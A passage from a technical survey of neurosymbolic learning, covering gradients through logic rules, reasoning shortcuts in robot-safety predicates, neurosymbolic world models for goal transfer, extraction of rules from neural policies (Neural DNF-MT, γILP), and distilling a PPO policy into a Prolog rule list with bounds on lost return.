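### How a label on a rule trains its parts

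Let a be the value of `holding` and b the value of `close`, so the rule's result is ab. A small change in a changes the result in proportion to b:

$$\frac{\partial (ab)}{\partial a} = b$$

Suppose the scissors are across the room from the only person, the scene is safe, and the network outputs a = 0.6 and b = 0.01. The loss is −log(1 − ab), and its gradient with respect to a is b/(1 − ab), or about 0.01. If b were 0.9, the gradient would be about 1.96, roughly 195 times as large.

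The tiny gradient is reasonable, because this scene is safe whatever the robot is holding. But a safe scene gives `holding` a useful gradient only if the rest of the rule nearly applies. Thousands of safe images with the scissors far from anyone would barely train it. Longer rules make this worse, because the gradient on one atom is proportional to the product of all the other atoms' values.

For unsafe scenes, by contrast, the gradient on a does not depend on b. The loss is −log(ab) = −log a − log b, so the gradient is −1/a. With a at 0.6, it is −1.67 whether b is 0.01 or 0.9. This also makes sense, since an unsafe label implies that both atoms are true.

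The cancellation fails if the image contains several pairs of scissors. As with GRAIL's ladders, the pair with the highest value gets nearly all the gradient, even if the robot is holding a different pair.

### Accuracy on real images

Ye and colleagues also collected REASON, a dataset of real robot scenes with labels for predicates and rules. It covers seven tasks, such as recognising when the robot holds an object above a laptop or points one at a person. They compared NEUPRO with a neural classifier trained separately for each task and with two small vision-language models, Qwen3.5 (9 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-VL2 (4 billion). The table gives the share of scenes each system classified correctly.

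| Task | NEUPRO | Separate classifiers | Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5 given the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Cabinet | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Near | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Above | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Collision | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Close | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Pointing | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| All tasks together | 0.92 | – | 0.55 | 0.55 |

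The main argument for rules here is that one NEUPRO model handles all seven tasks, and its verdicts can be traced to specific atoms. The advantage in accuracy is less clear. The ordinary classifiers came within four points of NEUPRO on four of the tasks, and NEUPRO's lead on the other three may come partly from Grounding DINO, since the classifiers worked directly from the images.

The two vision-language models did badly, and putting the rules in the prompt often made Qwen3.5 do worse. Both models are small, so their results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

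Another test kept an object's position the same but changed its type. For example, holding a cup above a laptop is unsafe, but holding a towel there is safe. NEUPRO judged every scene correctly. Qwen3.5 got 0% of the hard objects and 96% of the soft ones right because it called nearly everything safe. However, NEUPRO had background facts about which objects are hard, so it didn't have to learn this from the images.

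NEUPRO also recognised all eight tested predicates more accurately than the vision-language models did. Ye and colleagues used only five test images per predicate, so one misjudged image could change a result by as much as 20 percentage points. The predicates stayed accurate on new objects and when reused in a rule for a different task. A classifier with a single safe-or-unsafe output has no separate predicate, such as `closeby`, that another task could reuse.

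NEUPRO evaluates single images, so it cannot tell whether a cup is about to fall. If Grounding DINO misses a person, the scissors rule has nobody to apply to, so NEUPRO can classify a dangerous scene as safe.

### Right verdicts from wrong predicates

High accuracy on whole rules does not show that the predicates are right. The table lists every combination of the two conditions in the scissors rule, along with two wrong readings of the predicates. Each pair of numbers gives the values of `holding` and `close`.

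| Scissors | Label | Intended | Swapped | Lumped together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the gripper, near a person | unsafe | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| In the gripper, far from people | safe | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| On the table, near a person | safe | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| On the table, far from people | safe | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

In the swapped reading, `holding` detects closeness and `close` detects holding. In the last column, `close` is always true and `holding` alone determines whether the rule is satisfied. Both readings give the correct result in every scene, so labels for the rule's result cannot show that either is wrong. They are reasoning shortcuts, like the GRAIL predicates that matched the wrong ladder.

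Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting such shortcuts:

$$\text{shortcuts} = \sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\} - 1$$

Here g is a true combination of predicate values, α(g) is the combination the network outputs for it, and β maps a combination to its verdict under the rules. The formula counts every α that leaves all verdicts unchanged, then subtracts one for the intended α. In the scissors example, the unsafe combination must map to itself, but each of the three safe combinations can map to any of the three. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 choices of α, of which 26 are shortcuts.

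The predicates are identifiable when the intended reading is the only one that fits the labels perfectly. If other readings also fit perfectly, more images don't help, because the table already contains every possible case. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) distinguishes shortcuts from ordinary training failures on the basis that better training or more examples can remove a reading that fits the labels poorly, but not a shortcut, which fits them perfectly. Soft truth values don't help either, since softening the rules usually preserves the solutions that were already optimal, including the unintended ones (*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, 2023).

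Shortcuts do harm when someone reuses the predicates. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop for pedestrians or red lights and confuses the two. It stops correctly every time, but it may give a red light as the reason when it stopped for a pedestrian. If someone then installs the same predicates in an ambulance and adds a rule that it may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive at pedestrians. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would also be worthless, because it would apply to whatever `pedestrian` computes, which may not be the presence of a pedestrian.

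### Labels and rules that exclude the wrong readings

The most direct remedy is to label some predicates. In the scissors example, labelling both predicates when the scissors are in the gripper and far from people excludes the swapped reading and the lumped one, leaving 9 of the 27 readings. Labelling the third row of the table as well leaves 3, and labelling the fourth leaves only the intended one. A network that can learn any mapping therefore needs predicate labels for every ambiguous combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each new predicate.

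Extra rules can do the same job. Suppose people also label whether the gripper is in use:

```
busy :- holding(Robot, Scissors).
```

This determines `holding` in every scene. But `close` is still determined only while the robot is holding the scissors. When the scissors are on the table, `close` can take either value without affecting a verdict, so four readings remain. A third rule that depends on `close` alone, such as one requiring the robot to slow down, would leave only the intended reading.

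An extra rule can exclude less than it seems to. Marconato and colleagues discuss a network that learns to read handwritten digits only from their sums. Its two training examples are a 4 and a 5, with sum 9, and a 3 and a 2, with sum 5. If the products, 20 and 6, are added, a network that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 still gets both the sums and the products right, although the paper states that only the correct reading remains. A further label for whether the first digit is larger would exclude this swap.

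In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) study whether a set of rules determines its concepts uniquely, assuming that the network never merges two concept values into one. If swapping two values leaves every rule satisfied, there is a shortcut. Even if no such swap exists, rearranging three or more values might still satisfy every rule. Their repair algorithm adds constraints until only the intended reading is left, and needs at most one round per wrong reading. Checking for shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large set of rules, and finding the smallest repair is NP-hard.

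Another option is to restrict each predicate's inputs. If `holding` gets no information about people and `close` gets none about the gripper, all 26 shortcuts disappear, because neither predicate can compute what the other should. NEUPRO selects features by object, which may help, though a detector's features can also contain information about an object's surroundings. Its rules also share predicates, so a wrong interpretation of a predicate has to fit several rules at once. Ye and colleagues don't count the shortcuts that their rules leave open, and five images per predicate are too few to show that there are none.

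Without predicate labels, one can still train several networks and compare their predicates. If the networks produce the same verdict in every case but different values for `close`, the rules probably don't determine what `close` means. Matching values for `close` are less informative, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

### Changing the goal of a trained agent

Reward is an even weaker label than a safety verdict because it is often zero in all but a few states. This matters for agents that use a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what will happen after each action. DreamerV3, a leading example, trains its policy on imagined episodes in its world model. One of its networks predicts the reward, and another predicts whether the episode will continue. Both are specific to the training task, so the agent cannot simply switch to a new goal.

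Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, replace these two networks. In their version, a network estimates a few named properties, such as the agent's coordinates, and a formula written by a person computes the reward from those properties alone:

$$p(r \mid z, h) = \sum_s p(r \mid s)\, p(s \mid z, h)$$

Here z and h are the simulator's internal state, s runs over the possible values of the properties, and r is the reward. If the goal is column 8, row 2, and the network gives probabilities of 0.9 for the column and 0.8 for the row, the predicted probability of a reward is 0.72. A person can move the goal by changing two numbers in the formula. The policy is still a neural network, so the symbols specify the agent's goal but don't explain how it chooses actions.

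Reward alone can't determine the coordinates. In the smallest test environment, which has four rooms of 3 × 3 cells, the reward shows only whether the agent is at the goal. Each of the other 35 or more cells could have any coordinates except the goal's, which allows at least 35^35 assignments, or about 10^54. Nearly all of these would put a new goal in the wrong place.

Tamassia and colleagues compared three levels of supervision. With full supervision, the network learns from the true properties in every state. With partial supervision, it gets them only in certain states, such as the centres of the four rooms. With no supervision, it learns only from the reward. Partial supervision can lead the network to predict one of the labelled positions everywhere, so they added a term that discourages overconfident predictions.

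The tests used two sizes of a 2D four-room grid, two versions of a 3D four-room environment, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. After training, the goal moved to the opposite room or, in Sokoban, the boxes had to go to new targets. The agents first had to plan a route by searching through imagined actions, without further learning. The table gives the share of episodes in which they succeeded.

| Task | Full supervision | Partial supervision |
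|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 87% |
| Medium | 82% | 73% |
| Hard | 51% | 49% |
| Overall | 75.6% | 69.6% |

With a perfect simulator, the same search succeeded in 79.3% of the 135 episodes, only five more episodes than with full supervision. Most failures therefore came from the limited search, which considered 256 possibilities per step, rather than from wrong symbols or a bad world model.

Partial supervision did well, but the labels already covered the goals used in testing. The labelled room centres include the new goal, and the Sokoban labels include states with all the boxes on the test targets. A goal in an unlabelled corner would have been a harder test.

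In a second experiment, the agents trained a new policy entirely in imagination. Agents with full supervision adapted almost immediately in all five environments, and those with partial supervision struggled only in the larger 3D one. Agents without symbol labels also adapted in four of the five, but they first had to learn new reward predictors from old recordings relabelled with the new rewards. DreamerV3 had the same relabelled recordings but adapted only in the smallest grid, and only when it could retrain its whole world model.

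This comparison overstates the benefit of the symbolic formula. DreamerV3 had already failed to learn the original task reliably in Sokoban and the larger grid, so it would not be expected to adapt there. The supervised agents also had symbol labels, which DreamerV3 lacked. These labels were evidently a strong training signal in themselves, because the supervised agents performed equally well when Tamassia and colleagues stopped image reconstruction from shaping the world model, whereas DreamerV3 failed badly without it.

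The experiments also changed only the goal and kept the walls in place, so they don't test new layouts. A new goal must use properties the agent already tracks. For example, an agent that tracks only coordinates can't be given the goal of reaching a cell while facing north.

### Complete rules for a small world

More rules might exclude the many interpretations that reward allows. In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) give their system every rule of its environment, including what each action does, and only the network that recognises objects in the image has to learn.

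In the main environment, the agent must step on a button to open a door, avoid lava and reach a goal in the next room. Each training episode has three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava, and whether the door opened. The rules provide the rest of the supervision. For example, if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, and the cell to its right is not the door, that cell must be a wall. The state the network recognises in each new image must also match the state the rules predicted from the previous image.

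Andreoni and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well the network recognised objects. The score is 1 for perfect recognition and falls when the network misses objects or detects ones that aren't there.

| Training method | 3,200 episodes | 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Without the term against early certainty | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Without the block on conditions | 0.25 | 0.15 |
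| Minimum and maximum for "and" and "or" | 0.18 | 0.20 |

So complete rules and a few labels per episode can be enough to learn the intended predicates. The network's design helped because it processes each cell separately, which prevents `wall` from depending on neighbouring cells. The images are also simple drawings with only six kinds of object.

The third row of the table shows what happens when a network can satisfy a rule by predicting that its condition is false. "If the agent is here and can't move right, there is a wall" is true everywhere if the network never detects an agent. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes the general problem, in which a model can satisfy "if P then Q" by always predicting that P is false, without learning Q. Andreoni and colleagues prevent this by blocking the gradient to the condition,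 so the network can learn only about walls from this rule.

Unlike the shortcuts in the scissors example, these failures show up during training. In a simpler sliding puzzle, seven of ten runs trained without the term that discourages early certainty satisfied the constraints, and all seven recognised every object correctly. The other three got stuck without satisfying the constraints, so a developer could spot and discard them.

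Once trained, NEUPRO plans a whole route from the first image, using the rules to work out what each action would do. Its best version reached the goal in 96.3% of test cases, and in 88.4% on a new layout with three times as much lava, without retraining. In another test, the door opened and closed at every step once the agent had pressed the button. After a person replaced the rules for what actions do, NEUPRO succeeded in 94.9% of cases. LeWorldModel, a purely neural world model, succeeded in 7.2%, but it has no rules that a person could replace to describe the new door.

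Andreoni and colleagues assume that the whole grid is visible, that nothing happens by chance and that all the rules are known, which is rarely true for robots. They warn that less complete rules may introduce reasoning shortcuts.

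## Neural DNF-MT: a network trained to be read off as rules

Most of the systems described so far start from rules and learn weights or predicates for them, but *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) starts from a neural network. It trains the network without rule templates, but gives it a structure that can later be translated into a logic program. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, an "or" of "ands" such as "(A and B) or (C and not D)". The network has a layer of soft "ands" followed by a layer of soft "ors", with one "or" per action. If the translation were exact, the program would account for every decision, whereas BlendRL's rules account for only part of its behavior.

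### A node that acts like "and"

Truth values here run from −1 (false) to 1 (true). A node with inputs $x_i$ and weights $w_i$ computes

$$\hat y = \tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + \beta\Big), \qquad \beta = \delta\Big(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\Big)$$

The node acts like "and" if δ is 1 and like "or" if δ is −1. In an "and", a positive weight means the input should be true, a negative weight means it should be false, and a zero weight means it doesn't matter. An output above 0 counts as true.

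For "a and not b", weights of 6 and −6 give β = 6 − 12 = −6. If a is true and b is false, the sum is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, and tanh(6) is almost exactly 1, so the node is true. If both are true, the sum is 6 − 6 − 6 = −6, so the node is false.

A softmax over the "or" nodes gives the action probabilities, and PPO trains the network. Training raises the size of δ gradually from 0.1 to 1, because starting at 1 may keep the network from learning any rules.

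Extra loss terms encourage values that are easy to read as logic. One pushes the weights of the "or" layer towards 0, 6 or −6, and another encourages exactly one action to be true when the policy is nearly certain. The first had little effect in practice, since its coefficient was 0 in one environment with an encoder and 0.000001 in Blackjack. No such term applies to the weights of the "and" layer, so a trained network can still be hard to read as logic.

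### From weights to a program

The translation has five steps:

1. If an encoder has turned a complex observation into invented predicates, replace each predicate's value with 1 or −1, according to its sign.
2. Remove every connection that the policy can do without. For a deterministic policy, the agent's path must stay the same. For a stochastic one, no action probability may change by more than 0.001.
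3. Choose a cut-off, set all weights below it to 0 and the others to 6 or −6, and replace tanh with a hard step. For stochastic policies, this applies only to the "and" layer, because the "or" layer's weights determine the probabilities.
4. Remove unnecessary connections again.
5. Write each remaining node as a rule.

One test environment is a corridor of four cells in which the agent must get from cell 0 to cell 3. In cell 1, going left moves the agent right and vice versa. If the agent sees its cell number, the result is a program in answer set programming, a logic language in which `not` means that something cannot be derived:

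```
action(left)  :- in_s_1.
action(right) :- not in_s_1.
```

If the agent sees only the walls beside it, cells 1 and 2 look the same, and without a memory it has to choose at random. The result is then in ProbLog, a logic language with probabilities, where `\+` means "not":

```
0.581::action(left); 0.419::action(right) :-
    \+ left_wall_present, \+ right_wall_present.
```

An even split would be ideal and would take nine steps on average.

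Checking only the agent's path can miss errors elsewhere. In a corridor of 11 cells, the agent starts in cell 7, the goal is cell 3, and directions are swapped in cells 5 to 8. The extracted program goes right in cells 5, 6 and 7 and left everywhere else, which is correct along the path but wrong in cell 8. An agent that started there would choose left and move to cell 9, then choose left and move back to cell 8, repeating this forever. The starting cell never changed in the experiments, so the returns don't show the problem.

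### What the equivalence proof covers

Baugh and colleagues prove that a thresholded node and its rule always agree. If v of an "and" node's conditions fail, the sum inside the tanh is 6(1 − 2v). This is 6 if every condition holds and −6 or lower otherwise, as "and" requires. A similar argument works for "or". The proof also works in reverse, so a person can turn a rule into a node. The proof requires every input to be exactly 1 or −1, and it does not cover the encoder.

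The proof applies only to the network after thresholding. With arbitrary weights, the sum is the largest weight minus twice the total weight of the failed conditions, with all weights taken in absolute value. An "and" node can therefore stay true when some conditions fail, as long as their total weight is less than half the largest weight.

If a node has weights 3, 1 and 1 and only its second condition fails, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1, so the node is true. Thresholding sets all three weights to 6, so the sum becomes 6 − 12 = −6 and the node is false. The trained node computed "the first condition and at least one of the others", but the rule after thresholding requires all three.

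If β used the smallest nonzero weight instead of the largest, the node would be false whenever any condition failed, but Baugh and colleagues found that version harder to train.

The "or" layer has the same problem. One agent had an "or" node for opening doors with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. When only the input with weight 0.76 was true, it was too weak to trigger the action, and the agent turned right. Thresholding made all three inputs equally strong, so the program output both "turn right" and "open a door".

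### Returns before and after translation

Besides the corridors, the tests included Blackjack, a taxi task in which the agent picks up and delivers a passenger on a small grid, and Door Corridor, where the agent opens three doors on the way to a goal. The table gives average returns for an ordinary network, the trained DNF network and the translated policy.

| Task | Ordinary network | DNF network | After translation |
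|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cells, cell number visible | −3.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| 4 cells, only walls visible | −9.34 | −9.34 | −9.61 |
| 5 cells, only walls visible | −14.30 | −14.21 | −15.36 |
| 11 cells, only walls visible | −17.63 | −17.43 | −17.36 |
| Blackjack | −0.057 | −0.068 | −0.099 |
| Taxi | 7.55 | 7.42 | 7.60 |
| Door Corridor | −8.00 | −8.00 | −8.00 |

Translating the network into rules didn't reduce performance in the simplest tasks, but it clearly did in Blackjack. The share of states in which the agent's preferred action differed from a reference strategy rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and Baugh and colleagues traced the change to thresholding. They don't report returns after each step of the translation.

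When the translated taxi agents always took their most probable action, they failed to finish from an average of 3.3 of the 300 starting positions, which their average return doesn't reveal. Baugh and colleagues found no settings that let PPO train the DNF network on this task, so they trained it to copy an ordinary network.

In Door Corridor, 6 of 32 training runs never learned to finish. Twenty-five of the other 26 produced a working program, and the −8.00 is the average for those 25.

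The ProbLog programs were too slow to test directly, so their returns come from the thresholded networks. A game of Blackjack took about two seconds in ProbLog and less than a millisecond in the network. The Blackjack program is also hard to read, with 37 rules for the "and" nodes and 201 statements of action probabilities.

### Splitting a node into several rules

A node that tolerates some failed conditions needs more than one rule. Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, give the example of an "and" with weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. Half the largest weight is 3, so one of the three weak conditions may fail, but two may not. With a low cut-off, thresholding produces a rule that requires all five conditions, which is too strict. With a high cut-off, the rule ignores the weak conditions entirely, which is too lenient. Their method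 writes three rules, each leaving out a different weak condition:

```
c :- not a1, not a3, a4, not a5.
c :- not a1, not a2, not a3, not a5.
c :- not a1, not a2, a4, not a5.
```

Together these match the original node on every input made up of 1s and −1s. The method lost less accuracy than thresholding on nine of ten classification datasets. On a mushroom dataset, the F1 score fell by 0.029 instead of 0.316. But search time grows exponentially with the number of inputs a node uses, and the "or" layer still needs thresholding because its inputs often lie between −1 and 1. Nobody has reported whether the method would repair the Blackjack policy.

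The same experiments also compare the network with decision trees, which the policy tests do not. On a dataset of car ratings, the network produced about 26 rules with an F1 score of 0.935, while the tree had 109 branches and scored 0.959. On a forest cover dataset, the network produced 39 rules and scored 0.823, while the tree had 868 branches and scored 0.914. The forest rules look simpler than they are, because another neural network computes the predicates they use as conditions.

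Training a discrete policy from the start avoids the conversion. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, which uses PPO to train a decision tree with hard yes-or-no splits. In *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) train policies that compile directly into logic circuits. These policies earned returns competitive with those of ordinary networks on five simulated control tasks. A person can inspect which inputs affect such a circuit's decisions, but a short list of rules is more informative.

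Even a lossless conversion may not give the best discrete policy. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) makes this point about networks in which each unit learns a logic gate, where choosing the most probable gate for every unit can give a worse circuit than some other combination of gates.

### Editing a policy with unnamed predicates

In Door Corridor, the agent sees the 3 × 3 cells in front of it, and an encoder turns this view into 16 invented predicates. Baugh and colleagues changed the game so that the agent had to stop in front of the goal and activate it, instead of walking into it. An ordinary network trained on the original game failed. They then edited the program by hand. The edited version has four rules, and one of them makes the agent activate whatever is in front of it if two invented predicates are true and a third is false:

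```
action(toggle) :- a_1, not a_3, a_12.
```

They translated the edited program back into a network. Without retraining, the network finished the task in the fewest possible steps. A similar edit worked for a version of the task in which the agent had to stand on the goal and activate it.

To write such a rule, though, a person has to know what `a_1` and `a_12` compute. NLRL's invented predicates were at least combinations of named ones, but `a_1` and `a_12` come from an encoder. Baugh and colleagues use a solver to look for the smallest set of raw observations that defines each predicate. In their follow-up on splitting nodes, they acknowledge that the solver may find no solution, and propose predicates that compare one input with a learned threshold, such as "this measurement is above 3.2". These are easy to read, but they can't express a relation such as `left_of`.

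The rules are also propositional, so they apply only to a fixed list of inputs. The taxi agent observes the whole situation as a single number, and its rules list dozens of these numbers, as in `\+state(28)`. A larger grid would change the numbering and make the rules useless. The Door Corridor rules might work in a longer corridor, because the view in front of each door would be the same, but Baugh and colleagues used only one corridor.

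### First-order rules from images

*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) describes γILP, a system that uses unlabeled images of objects and reads rules with variables from a network's weights. It groups similar images into clusters and trains a network whose inputs are the truth values of all the atoms a rule might contain. The weights into each node add up to 1, and atoms with enough weight become part of the rule.

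In one test, the objects were handwritten digits, and the system received relations such as "is the successor of" without being told which digit each image showed. It learned complete rules for predecessor, odd, even and less-than. Its rules for multiples of 3 and 5 were correct but incomplete, because the full rules need at least four and six variables respectively, and the system could not find rules with that many variables within the time limit.

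A harder test used pictures of coloured shapes and supplied no relations. The system had to recognise pictures with a red object, pictures with a triangle, and pictures with two pairs of objects, where each pair shares a shape but only one pair shares a colour. The table gives the share of pictures each method classified correctly, compared with the half that guessing would get right.

| Method | Two pairs | Red object | Triangle |
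|---|---|---|---|
| γILP | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Propositional rules on image clusters | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neural image classifier | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The tests are small, with 30 training and 30 test pictures per task, and γILP's scores are the best of ten runs. First-order rules barely improved on propositional ones, since a difference of 0.05 is fewer than two pictures.

The final rules also go beyond what the network learned. On the two-pairs task, it learned one rule about triangles and another about circles. Each uses an unnamed predicate that checks only whether a picture contains an object from each of two clusters. Language models described the clusters as having the same shape but different colours. Gao and colleagues then merged the descriptions into a rule about any two objects with the same shape and different colours, which also covers squares. The merged rule accepts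 every correct picture but also some wrong ones, because it ignores the second pair.

### A proof for any number of objects

A network can match first-order rules exactly when it receives true relations instead of images. Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, train small networks on family trees and graphs with 10 to 40 objects, then calculate bounds on the output that hold for any number of objects. In one network for "has a father", the output is always about −8.4 for a person without a father and 15.4 for a person with one, so the network computes that relation exactly. The proof applies to the trained network with its learned weights, not to a thresholded copy.

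On the main tasks, 74 of 100 attempts produced a complete proof, as did 22 of 40 on supporting tasks. The extracted formulas also revealed errors that testing had missed. Two networks that counted a node's outgoing links made no mistakes on the test graphs, but they worked only on graphs with at least one node that wasn't red.

None of these networks chooses actions, and the proofs ignore the rounding errors of real hardware. Checking a network also requires knowing the correct rule in advance, which is rarely possible for a policy. Extracting a formula doesn't require this, but the formula can be very long. The one for "adjacent to a red node" had 355,428 characters before it was simplified to one short rule.

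## A neural policy rewritten as a Prolog program and moved to new grid sizes

Neural DNF-MT depends on a network designed for conversion into rules. Garrido-Merchán starts from an ordinary PPO network and writes a separate rule-based policy that imitates its choices. This works with any trained network, but the rules may not always match its choices. Garrido-Merchán measures how often the two policies differ, how much return is lost as a result, and how well both perform on grids of other sizes.

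### From recorded choices to an ordered list

The first environment, KeyDoor, is a grid with two small rooms. The agent must pick up a key in the left room, open a door in the wall and reach a goal in the right room. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.01 for each step, and the discount factor is 0.99. The positions of the agent, key, door and goal change between episodes, but the grid is small enough for a computer to list all 16,944 states the agent can reach.

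After training the network, Garrido-Merchán freezes it and records its most probable action in each state and how often it visits that state. An induction program then builds a list of rules one at a time. It makes each rule more specific by adding up to three conditions from a hand-written set of predicates, and scores every version by its coverage times its precision. For example, a rule that covers 30% of the network's visits and matches its action in 90% of them scores 0.27. A stricter version that covers 20% and always matches scores 0.20, so the program prefers the looser rule.

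One of the finished lists looks like this in simplified notation:

```
move(D) :- dir_to(goal, D).
pickup  :- on_key, not door_open, not same_room_goal.
move(D) :- dir_to(key, D).
toggle  :- adj_door, carrying_key.
move(D) :- dir_to(door, D), carrying_key.
pickup  :- not adj_door.
move(up).
```

The list runs in Prolog, a logic programming language, and the agent takes the action from the first rule that applies. The variable `D` stands for a direction, so a single rule covers all four moves. The first rule sends the agent to the goal, but it has no effect until the door is open, because `dir_to` finds a direction only if there is an open path.

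In the last stage, a search tries to improve the list by adding a more specific rule, changing the order or deleting a rule. It keeps an edit only if the return rises by at least a set margin. Because KeyDoor is finite and its dynamics are known, the search can calculate the exact return by solving a system of linear equations with one equation per state. Every accepted edit is therefore a real improvement, and the search must eventually stop because the return has a maximum. It can still miss an improvement that requires two edits at once.

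### What a disagreement can cost

Garrido-Merchán proves a limit on how much return the rules can lose:

$$J(T) - J(S) \le \frac{2 R_{\max}\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

J(T) is the teacher's return when it always takes its most probable action, and J(S) is the student's return. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a single reward, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the disagreement rate, weighted by the teacher's discounted visits.

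To see why this holds, imagine an agent that follows the teacher for n steps and then the student. With n = 0 it is the student, and as n grows it becomes the teacher. Each extra step with the teacher changes the return by the advantage of the teacher's action, which is how much the student would gain by taking that action once and then continuing on its own. Adding up these changes gives

$$J(T) - J(S) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_s d(s)\, A(s)$$

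where d(s) is the share of the teacher's discounted visits spent in state s, and A(s) is the advantage there. If the two policies agree in a state, A(s) is 0. If they disagree, it is at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, because discounted returns always lie between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The states where they disagree have a total share of ε, and multiplying these numbers gives the limit.

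With fully trained teachers, the rules disagreed with the teacher on about 5% of visits. $R_{\max}$ is 0.99 in KeyDoor, so the limit on the loss is 2 × 0.99 × 0.05 / 0.01², or 990. This limit is uninformative because every policy in KeyDoor earns between −1 and 0.99. The student actually earned 0.073 more than the teacher. The limit would fall below 0.1 only if the rules disagreed on fewer than about one visit in 200,000.

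The formula has a squared factor because a student that makes a mistake may reach states the teacher never visited, where it is likely to make more. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a student has a 0.1% chance of a first mistake at each step and does everything wrong afterwards. Over 500 steps, it would go wrong on about 107 of them on average. If its mistakes were independent, it would average half a mistake.

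Their remedy, DAgger, runs the student, records the action the teacher would have taken in each state the student reached, adds these states and actions to the training data, and trains the student again. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the student's mistakes lead to. The student's total loss then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, provided the teacher can recover from any single mistake with little added loss. KeyDoor doesn't need DAgger because the induction program already has the teacher's action for every reachable state.

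### Weighing disagreements by their cost

A disagreement rate also counts every disagreement equally. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) construct a task where this ranks the worse of two students higher. That student agrees with the teacher almost everywhere but misses the one turn that matters and receives no reward, while the other disagrees in a large share of states but comes within one point of the teacher's return.

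Their method, VIPER, therefore concentrates on states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the expected return. It collects data with DAgger and weights each state by the difference between the teacher's expected return there and its expected return after the worst possible action. It then trains a decision tree with CART, a standard algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at a threshold on one feature.

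Bastani and colleagues wanted trees because they are easy to check. They tried to prove that a tree would never miss the ball in a simple version of Pong. In doing so, they found a case where it did, and they fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer.

Garrido-Merchán's second certificate also weights disagreements by their cost. It replaces the worst possible advantage with the actual one in each state where the policies disagree:

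$$|J(T) - J(S)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s \in D} d(s)\, |A(s)|$$

D is the set of states where they disagree. With fully trained teachers, this gives 0.073, which is exactly the true difference. A typical disagreement changed the return by about 0.015, compared with the 198 assumed in the first formula.

The two numbers match because the teacher's action was never better than the student's where they disagreed, so no losses offset the gains. Counting only the disagreements where the teacher's action was better gives a guaranteed loss of zero. With teachers whose training stopped early, the rules were better in some states and worse in others. The certificate then gave 0.739 for the unedited rules, while the true difference was 0.366.

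But computing the certificate requires the student's expected return from every state, including the start of an episode, so anyone who can compute the certificate can compare the two returns directly. The certificate is more useful for finding which disagreements matter than for guaranteeing performance.

### Doing better than the teacher

Garrido-Merchán trained 15 networks until they solved nearly every episode and 15 more on a smaller budget of about 300,000 steps. The table shows approximate returns, with the teachers' values calculated from the reported differences.

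| Policy | Fully trained teachers | Teachers stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, most probable action | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Teacher, actions sampled by probability | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Rules before editing | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Rules after editing | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The best possible return is 0.812. The rules learned from fully trained teachers reached it without any edits. The 15 rule lists learned from the other teachers needed at most two edits. Fourteen of them also ended at 0.812, and the other ended at 0.8108.

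The edits raised the return but also raised disagreement with the teacher, from 29.2% to 31.5%. This makes sense given how the teacher failed. KeyDoor has no randomness after an episode starts, so a policy that always takes its most probable action can repeat the same useless actions forever. A teacher that samples its actions eventually escapes, which explains its much higher return. The teachers whose training was stopped early failed in about 30% of episodes when they always took the most probable action, and probably spent most of those episodes repeating useless actions. A student that solves these episodes has to disagree with the teacher on most of the visits in them.

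Fidelity to a bad teacher is therefore a poor goal. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* also treats extracted rules as a starting point. Its method, LEGIBLE, mines rules from a network, generalises them using knowledge of the task, then tests which generalisations improve performance.

### Repairs written by a language model

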